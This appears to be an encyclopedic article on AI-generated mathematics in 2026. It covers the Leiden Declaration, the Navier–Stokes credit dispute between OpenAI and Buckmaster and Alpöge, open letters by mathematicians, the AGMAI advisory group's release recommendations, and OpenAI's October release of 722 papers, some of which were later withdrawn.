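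The Leiden Declaration gives companies much less specific instructions. It asks that collaborations between mathematicians and industry meet the standards it sets for everyone else and let employees speak openly about company policy. It acknowledges that mathematicians have no established role in corporate decisions. The Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics at Carnegie Mellon endorsed the declaration and called its recommendations "intentionally modest".

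### The result measured against the declaration

Ochigame said the unit distance disproof raised concerns about closed access, poor attribution and secrecy over methods and computing, in a press release that co-author Michael Harris posted on his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner (2026). The disproof met some of the declaration's own standards, though, and fell short of others.

OpenAI did best on correctness. It had outsiders check the proof before the announcement, and the mathematicians wrote the kind of human explanation that the working group recommends. This was easier because the proof was short. Victor Wang, one of the nine, thought that people might have been less willing to check a longer one. The declaration objects to bare press releases, but OpenAI published the whole proof with its announcement. It did not wait for a journal, and announced the result only about two weeks after its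 staff gave the model the problem.

Attribution was the clearest failure. Wood wrote that the AI's paper did not properly reference closely related ideas in the literature. She told Scientific American that a person who knew those results and left them out would be guilty of "professional malpractice". Alon and colleagues supplied many of the missing references, but the declaration makes a paper's human authors responsible for its citations, and the AI's paper listed only OpenAI as an author.

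This also exposes a problem in the declaration. Listing Chen, Sellke and Sawhney as authors would have credited them with a proof they had not devised. When a reader of Silicon Reckoner asked whether citing the result would breach the rule on human authorship, Harris answered that it would depend on how a journal chose to identify the paper's authorship. The declaration ties credit to responsibility. In this case it would have made more sense to separate them, with named employees answering for the proof and its references without claiming to have found it.

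The working group also wants researchers to ask permission before using papers to train AI. Wang raised the same issue, asking whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had imagined that an AI might use their work to produce headline results with large financial consequences. He thought the published reasoning probably showed that the model had used their work.

OpenAI only partly met the demand to disclose its methods. It published the success rates but not the cost, the failures on other problems or the full reasoning. In August it released solutions to ten more problems, this time with Lean proofs. Willison (2026) called this "a decent level of transparency", but still wanted to see the prompts and noted that OpenAI had not given the number of failures.

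Lack of access to the model is a stronger objection to how OpenAI found the proof than to the proof itself. Anyone with the right training can read the argument without using the model, as the declaration's third value requires. But other researchers could not use the model to look for results of their own, which is the inequality described in the third threat.

OpenAI also treated a mathematical result as a measure of a product's general reasoning, which the declaration specifically criticises. The company wrote that the abilities behind the proof would be useful in biology, physics, engineering and medicine. One theorem is weak evidence for that claim, though it may well be true.

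### Mathematicians with doubts

Gowers attended the Leiden workshop but did not sign the declaration. In July, he wrote in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that he was glad it existed and agreed with most of its recommendations, but found it too confident in several places. He thought faulty proofs were already less of a problem than in September 2025, because the best models made fewer mistakes and he had just used Harmonic's system Aristotle to formalise a complicated paper without knowing any Lean. He worried less than the working group about exaggerated announcements, because plenty of people publicly correct them. He also did not want to defend the present journal system.

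Gowers disagreed mainly about ownership. He wrote that nobody had credited the unit distance solution to a human, and that nobody should. He expected the link between theorems and their discoverers to weaken. If one person gets an AI to solve an important problem and another works out how to explain the solution, he would give the second person most of the credit. He most feared the loss of mathematical culture, which would leave a vast literature and no community of people who understood it. The working group shares this fear, but Gowers thought that addressing it might require giving up some of the values the group wants to protect.

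He also questioned the demand for consent. Almost all new mathematics appears first on a free public server, and mathematicians are usually delighted when other people learn from their papers. Someone who objects when a machine learns from them needs a further reason, such as a fear of what more capable AI might do. Ochigame would presumably reply that the machine is a commercial product. He told Scientific American, in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, that the work of mathematicians who never meant to contribute to AI development is being used for it.

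In *The Leiden Declaration*, the mathematician David Bachman accused the working group of protecting the culture of mathematics more than its values. He thought it wrong to put individual credit ahead of progress. He also considered the text too weak in places. Mathematicians normally cite the results they use directly, but not the results behind those. Bachman argued that as AI proofs increasingly build on other AI proofs, human work will drop out of the references even if every model cites perfectly, and he found no recommendation that would prevent this. He also wanted guidance on a formal proof of ten billion lines, which a computer could check but nobody could read in a lifetime.

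A commenter on Silicon Reckoner called the declaration "basically obsolete" because it does not put formal verification at its centre. The working group does recommend formal proofs, and warns that they can misstate the theorem. But formal verification would not have addressed the main complaints in the unit distance case. The Lean versions confirm the argument without crediting Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna for their ideas or showing how many other problems the model failed to solve.

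Some supporters went further than the declaration itself. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, welcomed it and said he develops his own ideas without AI and avoids reading AI-generated text as best he can. In September, after AI had solved a far more famous problem, 25 Fields medallists issued their own declaration, which Howlett reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*.

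## The Navier–Stokes dispute and the open letters of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Only one other had been solved. The proof passed a check in Lean, so little of the dispute that followed concerned the mathematics. OpenAI had started work after hearing rumours about two mathematicians who were studying closely related equations, and one of the two had been putting his drafts into an OpenAI product for months. Within three days of the announcement, mathematicians published two open letters about AI companies' conduct in mathematics.

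### What OpenAI proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = *ν*∆*u* − ∇*p* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0,

where *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, *ν* the viscosity and *f* any outside force. The problem is whether a fluid in three dimensions that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup or a singularity. Viscosity tends to smooth the motion out, and ten years ago "nobody believed there was a singularity", Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

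The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space or in a pattern that repeats. Under C and D, a fluid can blow up in those two settings when a smooth force acts on it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) establishes C and D. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a vortex spirals inwards, becoming thinner and faster while its total energy stays finite. This was enough to resolve the prize problem but left open whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force.

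The hard part is keeping the force smooth. If any force were allowed, one could choose a flow that blows up, substitute it into the equation and calculate the force required, but that force would usually become infinite too. A simpler equation, *x*′ = *x*² + *f*, behaves the same way. The function *x* = 1/(1 − *t*)² becomes infinite at *t* = 1, but it requires *f* = 2/(1 − *t*)³ − 1/(1 − *t*)⁴, which is also unbounded. For *x* = 1/(1 − *t*), however, *x*′ and *x*² are equal, so no force is needed. OpenAI's system had to find a flow for which the equation's terms grow without limit but cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

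Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already come close. Their method combines infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, in what Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade". By 2023 they had used it to make a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, blow up. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth. According to Quanta Magazine, both AI-assisted groups relied heavily on this work and appear to have overcome that last obstacle.

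### Two projects and a rumour

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked for most of a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster describes the work as a personal collaboration that involved neither employer. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. The dates below come from the two sides' statements.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who reports it |
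|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain blowup for the Euler equations under a smooth force | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium problems have been solved and starts its own effort | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumour | Buckmaster |
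| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find the Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |
| 6 September | OpenAI completes the Lean check, and its staff speak to Buckmaster twice | OpenAI and Buckmaster |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge release three results, and Buckmaster publishes his account | Buckmaster |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof | OpenAI |

Both sides agree that the rumour prompted OpenAI to start its work. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, as writing, "We were curious if ours could do it too." The rumour was wrong, since the pair had solved an Euler problem and had only an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes.

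Accounts differ on what else OpenAI knew. Buckmaster says Alpöge had received tips that someone had passed information about their progress to OpenAI. The company says it realised only later whose work the rumour concerned. The agents found the proof 88 hours after the first of them began, so the project started no later than the morning of 2 September, and Buckmaster's email can't have prompted it. But OpenAI was still directing the agents when the email arrived.

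OpenAI's staff gave different groups of agents different versions of each open Millennium problem, including all four Navier–Stokes statements, along with some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. Partway through, they switched to a further trained version of the model. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents. Work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens, and Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports OpenAI's estimate that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. Epoch AI allows $300 for each problem in its Erdős test, so the same amount would cover 50,000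 attempts.

These details matter for judging how autonomously the agents worked. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical research, had told Alpöge there had been "very little human input", and that the work of a whole team emerged only during the calls on 6 September. OpenAI's published description supports his account of the team's role. According to OpenAI, the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so its staff may not have contributed any mathematics. But they chose which problem should get more computing and arranged for ideas to spread between groups, which are the team leader's tasks in Tao's olympiad comparison.

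### What happened on the calls

Buckmaster took part in the calls with Bubeck and another OpenAI mathematician, and Alpöge did not. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI proposed either that he and Alpöge post their Euler result and OpenAI post its Navier–Stokes result the next day, or that Buckmaster alone write the Navier–Stokes paper, acknowledging that an OpenAI model had solved the problem. He says that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author and complained that it would all be simple if Alpöge didn't work at Anthropic. He also says that when he told them he would go public if OpenAI released its result as proposed, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

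Live Science reports that both proposals required dropping Alpöge as an author, but in Buckmaster's account, that condition applied only to the single-author paper. He declined both.

OpenAI gives a very different account. It says it contacted the pair because the rumour led it to believe that they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and that it offered a simultaneous release and a joint announcement recognising their priority. It says it also offered to show them all its prompts and, later, the proof. Bubeck called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Live Science.

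The calls and some offer to coordinate are therefore established, but the alleged pressure over Alpöge and the remark about Buckmaster's career are unconfirmed. The accounts could be partly reconciled if OpenAI wanted to share credit with Buckmaster but keep a competitor's employee off the paper, although its statement describes an offer to both men.

### Whether the Codex drafts reached the model

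Buckmaster says he and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex. On the calls he asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. He was told the model did not look up user data, but got no answer about training.

OpenAI has since said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its public release. Bubeck has also denied using the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt the models. The company considered it unlikely that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but could not rule it out. A draft with Buckmaster's name removed would still contain the mathematics.

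According to Mills, OpenAI does not train on business customers' conversations by default, but people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. Live Science could not establish which kind of account Buckmaster had. The dates don't rule out an influence, since OpenAI began training the new model six days after the pair verified their Euler proof.

*Did AI Just Solve one of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (KDnuggets, 2026) reports that the company later said Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If so, the model can't have learned from the drafts of the August breakthrough. Only material from earlier months, when the pair were working through the literature and improving preliminary results, would remain in question.

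Buckmaster also became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI had used an outside force. He considered this "a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else working that way and didn't think a model would arrive at it in a few days from the problem statement. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Altman wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", which Buckmaster disputes.

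The similarity is weak evidence of a leak because Statements C and D explicitly allow a force, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The agents also obtained an unforced Euler result, which the pair did not have at the time. Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and was "not accusing anyone of anything". He has called for an independent investigation.

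### What the Lean proof leaves open

The Lean check leaves little doubt that the proof is correct, but the file would be identical whether the agents had devised the method, found it in a published paper or learned it from someone's drafts. Other records would be needed to settle the dispute:

| Question | Records that could answer it |
|---|---|
| What did OpenAI know when it began? | Dated messages in which its staff discussed the rumour |
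| How much did people guide the agents? | Every prompt, in order, with the material passed between groups |
| Where did the agents get their method? | Their messages up to the point where it first appears, and a list of the papers they opened |
| Did the model train on the drafts? | Buckmaster's account settings, and a search of the training data for passages from the drafts |
| What did Bubeck say about Alpöge? | Any recording or notes of the calls, with the texts and emails sent around them |

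OpenAI has most of these records. Even finding the drafts in the training data would not show that they made a difference. The company would have to train the model again without the drafts to test that directly, at enormous expense.

It is clearer who solved each problem first than who influenced whom. OpenAI recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the forced Euler problem, and claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself. Credit also extends to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, because both projects built on their work. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. The main text of OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. The company does not intend to claim the prize.

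On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force, as Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). The proof has a computer-checkable version. The result is stronger than OpenAI's because zero force is a special case of a smooth force, and it answers the question that statements C and D leave open. With Matei Coiculescu, the pair also released a corresponding proof for the Euler equations, where OpenAI had already announced an unforced result. The pair continued their project after OpenAI finished first, but these proofs do not show what OpenAI knew in September.

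OpenAI's decision to act on a rumour was controversial, whether or not it misused any data. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge had planned to spend weeks making their proofs readable but published early under outside pressure. He apologised for an Euler paper that "can only be described as AI slop". Tao warned that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour can set off a massive AI effort. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote that mathematicians, or most of them, had "rightly scorned" an AI company for doing this to two colleagues. Mathematicians have always raced each other, and OpenAI did prove something the pair had not, but few academics could respond to a rumour with millions of dollars' worth of computing, and the company was competing with one of its own customers.

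### The Caltech letter

The next day, 9 September, mathematicians and members of the California Institute of Technology published an open letter against the Caltech Mathathon, a student event. The organisers planned to give each team 40 hours and $20,000 worth of AI use to work on an unsolved problem. According to the event's website (Caltech Mathathon, 2026), a hundred teams would take part and would have to defend their results before leading mathematicians. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to supply $2 million in credits.

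*Open Letter about the Mathathon* eventually had 771 signatories, including Peter Scholze. They accused AI companies of research misconduct and of treating research mathematics as "an advertising opportunity". In their view, the companies rush to announce results before their competitors do, and leave mathematicians to check, explain and sometimes discredit those results without pay or acknowledgement. They contrasted this with a mathematician's ordinary duties of giving talks, training students and taking care not to overtake a colleague who has nearly finished a proof.

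The signatories made several objections to the event itself:

- Undergraduates may be unable to check what a model gives them, and the rules did not require them to post their results publicly afterwards.
- Forty hours is too short to understand, solve and explain a research problem.
- The companies would take credit for the students' efforts and gain influence over mathematics.
- Nobody could give every research mathematician $20,000 in credits to prove a result, so the event presented an unrealistic model of research.
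- Taking part could damage a young mathematician's reputation.

The complaint about checking is well founded. The organisers planned a second round of prizes after "the math community has had time to verify these results", which assumes that other people would do the checking. Their website also listed three recent AI results as evidence of rapid progress and marked one as unverified. The objection about understanding is weaker, because the judges were to assess how well the teams understood their results and give prizes for good explanations. Much of the danger to reputations would come from mathematicians who held participation against a student.

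The signatories also called the suggestion that AI can solve conjectures faster than people "empirically dubious". This position was hard to defend the day after OpenAI published a Navier–Stokes proof that its agents had found in 88 hours. AI systems had clearly been faster on some important conjectures, though how often they fail is a fair question.

OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship on 10 September. Dan Roberts, a research leader at the company, acknowledged that AI's rapid progress was disruptive for mathematics and said OpenAI wanted more contact with mathematicians. OpenAI later set up an advisory group. The event's website had listed ten supporters, including Anthropic, DARPA, the AI company Cognition and the investment firm 8VC. *OpenAI退出数学活动赞助，此前被批抢功制造“垃圾数学”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a Business Insider report, mentions no other withdrawals.

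The signatories had asked the organisers, many of whom were undergraduates, to abandon the event. The organisers replied the same day that they had not meant to cause such a stir, and thanked people for their feedback. They argued that events like theirs help young people stay hopeful at a confusing time and enthusiastic about mathematics. By November the event had a new name, the Caltech x SAIR Mathathon, according to Learning Curve's *How a Student-Led AI Math Contest Became a Lightning Rod*.

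### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They argued that AI companies want to solve famous problems to show off their models, whereas mathematicians solve problems mainly to gain understanding. They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for that goal, and said that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also raised concerns about plagiarism, attribution and rushed announcements, and warned that AI may produce mathematics faster than people can check and absorb it. By 16 September, more than 7,200 people had signed the letter.

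The medallists regard mathematics as an early case of a problem that affects other sciences, creative professions and society as a whole. The Association for Human Mathematics, which a group of mathematicians launched the same week, takes a similar view. Howlett reports that its founders had begun work on the association before the Navier–Stokes announcement.

Tao was the most notable signatory. He had spent years encouraging mathematicians to try AI and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. On 9 September he wrote of "that infamous advertisement" with mixed feelings and said the situation had become markedly worse. He now saw companies racing to build powerful autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society". His change of mind carries some weight because it is hard to dismiss him as hostile to the technology.

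The letter's main arguments apply whatever OpenAI did with Buckmaster's data, and would apply equally if the company had solved the problem without hearing any rumour.

### Mathematicians who disagreed

Gowers agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the medallists' letter, just as he had not signed the Leiden Declaration. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote out the cubes and repeatedly took the differences between neighbours, so that 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 gave 7, 19, 37 and 61, then 12, 18 and 24, then 6 and 6. He noticed that the same process on *n*th powers always ends in the constant *n*!. This did not lead him to a proof, but it helped him understand polynomials later. The story supports the medallists' claim that people learn from problems they fail to solve.

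Gowers objected to their ranking of understanding above problem-solving. He wrote that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, but others, including him, seek understanding so that they can solve problems, and he didn't want to tell them that their temperament was wrong. He also worried that the community would become bitterly divided. He disclosed that OpenAI gives him free access to its Pro models and early access to some others, but has never paid him.

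He found his own attitude well expressed by Jacob Tsimerman, who also did not sign. Tsimerman has a direct interest in the question, since he announced on the day he received his Fields Medal in 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. However, he had set out his views before that announcement.

The replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) were sharper. In one, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections would "not age well". He argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested and on proofs too long for one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups. In his view, building on machine-made formal proofs would extend that practice. He compared the skill of solving famous problems to the old skill of finding longitude,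 which satellite navigation has made unnecessary without anyone mourning it. This comparison assumes that a proof matters mainly for its result, just as a sailor needs only the ship's position, but the medallists believe that its main value lies in what people learn from finding and reading it.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, thought that the medallists had not gone far enough. He found it naive to complain that large corporations have different aims from mathematicians, and pointed out that universities and journals had rewarded output for decades. He wrote that hiring committees count papers, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming extremely good at producing them. He wanted 25 of the most influential people in mathematics to demand changes to how the profession rewards its members. His criticism is hard to answer because mathematicians have far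 more control over hiring and publication than they will ever have over OpenAI.

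## OpenAI's October 2026 release and the advisory group

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers reporting progress on 372 open problems. All the papers came from a model that nobody outside the company could use. A week earlier, nine mathematicians had published advice on how AI companies should release such results. OpenAI followed part of the advice, but not its opening request that companies stop testing unreleased models on advanced mathematical problems.

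### How the group came about

The Fields medallists' letter of 11 September led OpenAI to approach several mathematicians about joining an external advisory board. According to the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), the mathematicians it approached agreed with OpenAI to create AGMAI as an independent group instead, and invited others to join. Its nine members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. They work unpaid, publish their recommendations and offer advice to any AI company whose models are likely to matter to mathematics, but have no power over what a company does with that advice.

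AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which appeared on Terence Tao's blog on 21 September, names the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton as the group's host. The institute helps the group with computing, legal questions and communications.

The same day, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the internal model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had also resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, in most areas of mathematics. It said that the pace had surprised its mathematicians, but it gave no details of the results. A doctoral student working on a well-known conjecture therefore had reason to fear that OpenAI had already settled it, and had no way to find out. The first task of the advisory group, AGMAI, was to advise the company on releasing these results.

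### Hairer's reasons for joining

Martin Hairer, who won a Fields Medal in 2014, had signed the medallists' letter. The day after the announcement, Hairer (2026) wrote *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* in response to what he called a "torrent of misinformation" about the group. He said that OpenAI had not contacted all of the members, that nobody else took part in their conversations, and that, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements", they had signed nothing restricting what they could say publicly or whom they could consult.

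His main argument was that mathematicians who refuse to explain how to do better cannot complain about bad scholarship. AI companies had been posting major results on their own websites with "abject levels of scholarship" and little effort at presentation, and one of them was now asking for advice. He thought mathematicians should give it whether or not OpenAI was asking in good faith. He also expected that a flat refusal would let OpenAI portray mathematicians as "out of touch luddites". The letter he had signed called for the companies to address these problems urgently, so he felt it would be hypocritical to turn down the first chance to talk to one of them.

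Hairer conceded to the sceptics that nine people can't represent the range of opinion among mathematicians, that the companies can ignore the group's recommendations, and that it would be naive to expect them not to use its statements for publicity. Jérôme Buzzi, replying to the post, doubted that the exercise was useful at all. He said that a company with the slightest interest in academic standards could easily have hired mathematicians to help it meet them. He thought mathematicians would do better to organise among themselves.

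There are some reasons to doubt the group's independence. OpenAI chose whom to approach first, and the group's first task was a problem that OpenAI had created. Gowers has disclosed that he has free access to OpenAI's Pro models, and Srivastava helped to organise First Proof, which had accepted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. But these ties are slight, and the group's first publication was not one that OpenAI would have asked for.

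### What the group advised

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 29 September. Its opening paragraph notes that some companies test advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use, and adds, "we ask them to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models." The rest is advice for companies that continue this testing.

The group had asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. It says "a clear plurality" of respondents supported its recommendations, meaning more than supported any alternative, though not necessarily a majority.

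For a paper that some mathematician fully understands, the advice is conventional. That person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. For a paper that nobody yet understands, the company should:

- search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently;
- have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary mathematical paper, with a readable introduction and precise statements;
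- deposit the results in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, and refrain from using them to market its models;
- publish, for each result, the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- provide a formal proof as far as possible, and state clearly what remains unformalised;
- explain how it chose the problems, and how many others of comparable difficulty the models failed to solve.

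Under the recommendation on formal proofs, the company should supply a "challenge file" that states the theorem separately, so that a program can check that the proof establishes that theorem and not a different one.

AGMAI also wants companies to pay for the work of understanding what their models produce, in proportion to its importance and complexity. Existing non-profit institutions would decide how to spend the money, so that a company could not direct mathematicians' attention towards its own results. In a Spanish-language review, *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, Alonso (2026) gives grants and conferences as examples and adds that the group wants fair access to the technology so that science does not split into ranks.

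Capucci (2026), writing on Mastodon, liked that the group began by inviting companies not to do this kind of work at all. He also highlighted its suggestion that the companies would help mathematics more by giving every mathematician equal access to their best models.

### The results of 6 October

The release covered most areas of mathematics, and its best-known result concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The relevant zeros lie in the strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis states that they all have real part exactly 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region along the edge of the strip, and that region narrows higher up. The model's 199-page proof of a "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" rules out every zero with real part above 7/8. Because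 the zeros in the strip are symmetric about its centre line, none of them has real part below 1/8 either.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains what this means for primes. A standard formula predicts how many primes lie below a number *x*, and the new theorem limits the formula's error to roughly *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10⁸⁰, ignoring factors that grow much more slowly, that limit is about 10⁷⁰, while the full Riemann hypothesis would give about 10⁴⁰. The theorem is far weaker than the hypothesis, but it is the first to limit the error to *x* raised to a fixed power below 1. The same paper covers a large family of related functions and rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that number theorists have had to work around for decades.

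Leech and colleagues say the proof's technical contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible. They quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called the theorem "a very strong intermediate result that no one ever imagined would be proved" without a proof of the full hypothesis as well.

Another paper extends a famous result about polynomial equations from whole numbers to fractions. In 1970 mathematicians completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question for fractions had stayed open because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's 62-page proof does not need such a definition, but it relies on two other new results from the same release, both unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October.

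Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, sorts 188 of the papers into 103 groups in theoretical computer science, combinatorics, logic and neighbouring subjects. Some of the results are easy to state:

- Two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers can be multiplied in about *n*^(9/4) steps. The best exponent had been stuck near 2.37 for decades.
- If someone colours every point of the plane with one of five colours, some two points exactly 1 apart must share a colour.
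- Borsuk's conjecture, that any bounded shape in *d* dimensions can be cut into *d* + 1 pieces of smaller diameter, fails in nine dimensions.

None of the 372 entries solved a Millennium Prize problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) says OpenAI reported advances related to three of the five problems then unsolved, including the Riemann hypothesis.

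### How OpenAI produced them

Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. This procedure was far simpler than the Navier–Stokes effort, which used thousands of agents. If that is accurate, people had little opportunity to supply mathematics along the way. However, OpenAI disclosed that the quasi-Riemann proof, the most celebrated result in the release, did not come from the standard procedure.

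OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues convert this to 1 million to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000, and stress how rough the conversion is. On those figures, all 372 results together took at most about 7.4 billion tokens, while Navier–Stokes alone took about 130 billion. Because the three-hour figure is an average, a few results could have taken far more computing than the rest.

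### Formal checks and withdrawn papers

Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. These included the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and someone outside OpenAI repeated the check of its proof. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's main library, so it is very unlikely to misstate the hypothesis. At the time, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements of the other results matched the original problems.

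Results without a Lean proof are much less certain. Fortnow quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". On 7 October, less than 24 hours after publication, the company withdrew three of the unformalized manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. One of the withdrawn papers concerned a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. OpenAI had dated it 18 September, so the company apparently had the manuscript for more than two weeks before publication without noticing the mistake.

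The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, spelled out assumptions and replaced an outdated citation. A spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI welcomed scrutiny, tried to fix errors promptly and withdrew papers it couldn't repair. The spokesperson described this as the same iterative process that any research manuscript goes through.

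Seventeen altered papers out of 722 is 2.4%, which is not alarming for new research. But the figure covers only the first few days, and few people could have read a 199-page proof by then, let alone several hundred papers. A greater worry is that the papers depend on one another. A mathematician who publishes alone usually builds on work others have had years to test. Here, one wrong sign invalidated three papers at once, and at least four others in the release cite the quasi-Riemann proof. That proof has a Lean check, but many of the papers do not.

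### Why the number of failures matters

OpenAI had said that each of its ten solutions in August cost less than $2,000 to find but, as Willison noted at the time, it had not disclosed how many attempts had failed. If the model had tried 1,000 problems at that price to get those ten solutions, each would have cost up to $200,000 with the failures included.

The same ambiguity would have made October's results very hard to interpret. About 350 successes could come from 700 problems, a success rate of 50%, or from 35,000, a rate of 1%. A mathematician might reasonably try a model with the first rate on whatever problem was at hand. A model with the second rate would fail 99 times in 100, and for any problem without a Lean proof, somebody would have to read the attempt to find out whether it had failed.

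The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that this time OpenAI said how many problems its model had attempted, approximately 4,000. The success rate depends on what counts as a success. The counts in the second and third rows of the table below are calculated from the percentages that Leech and colleagues report.

| Standard | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
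|---|---|---|
| Some progress reported | 372 | 9% |
| Full solution reported | about 234 | 6% |
| Complete Lean proof provided | about 156 | 4% |

Most of the results that fall short of a full solution settle special cases. Even the lowest of these rates is well above what AI tools achieved on Erdős problems the previous winter, when Tao estimated the true success rate at one or two percent. The lists of problems were different, so comparing the rates gives only a rough measure of progress.

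Counting failures also raises the price per result. If each of the 4,000 problems used as much computing as the average success, each result cost about 11 times OpenAI's figure, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000, which is still low compared with a doctoral student's salary.

The total of 4,000 counts problems, but the model may have tried each one several times, so outsiders also need to know the number of attempts. A result that came from a single prompt to a single agent can still be the only good one out of ten such runs. The success rate also depends on which problems were chosen. Leech and colleagues compare the 9% with a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The model can hardly have become five times worse in a month, so the earlier problems were probably easier or more carefully selected. This is why AGMAI asked about failures on problems "of comparable difficulty".

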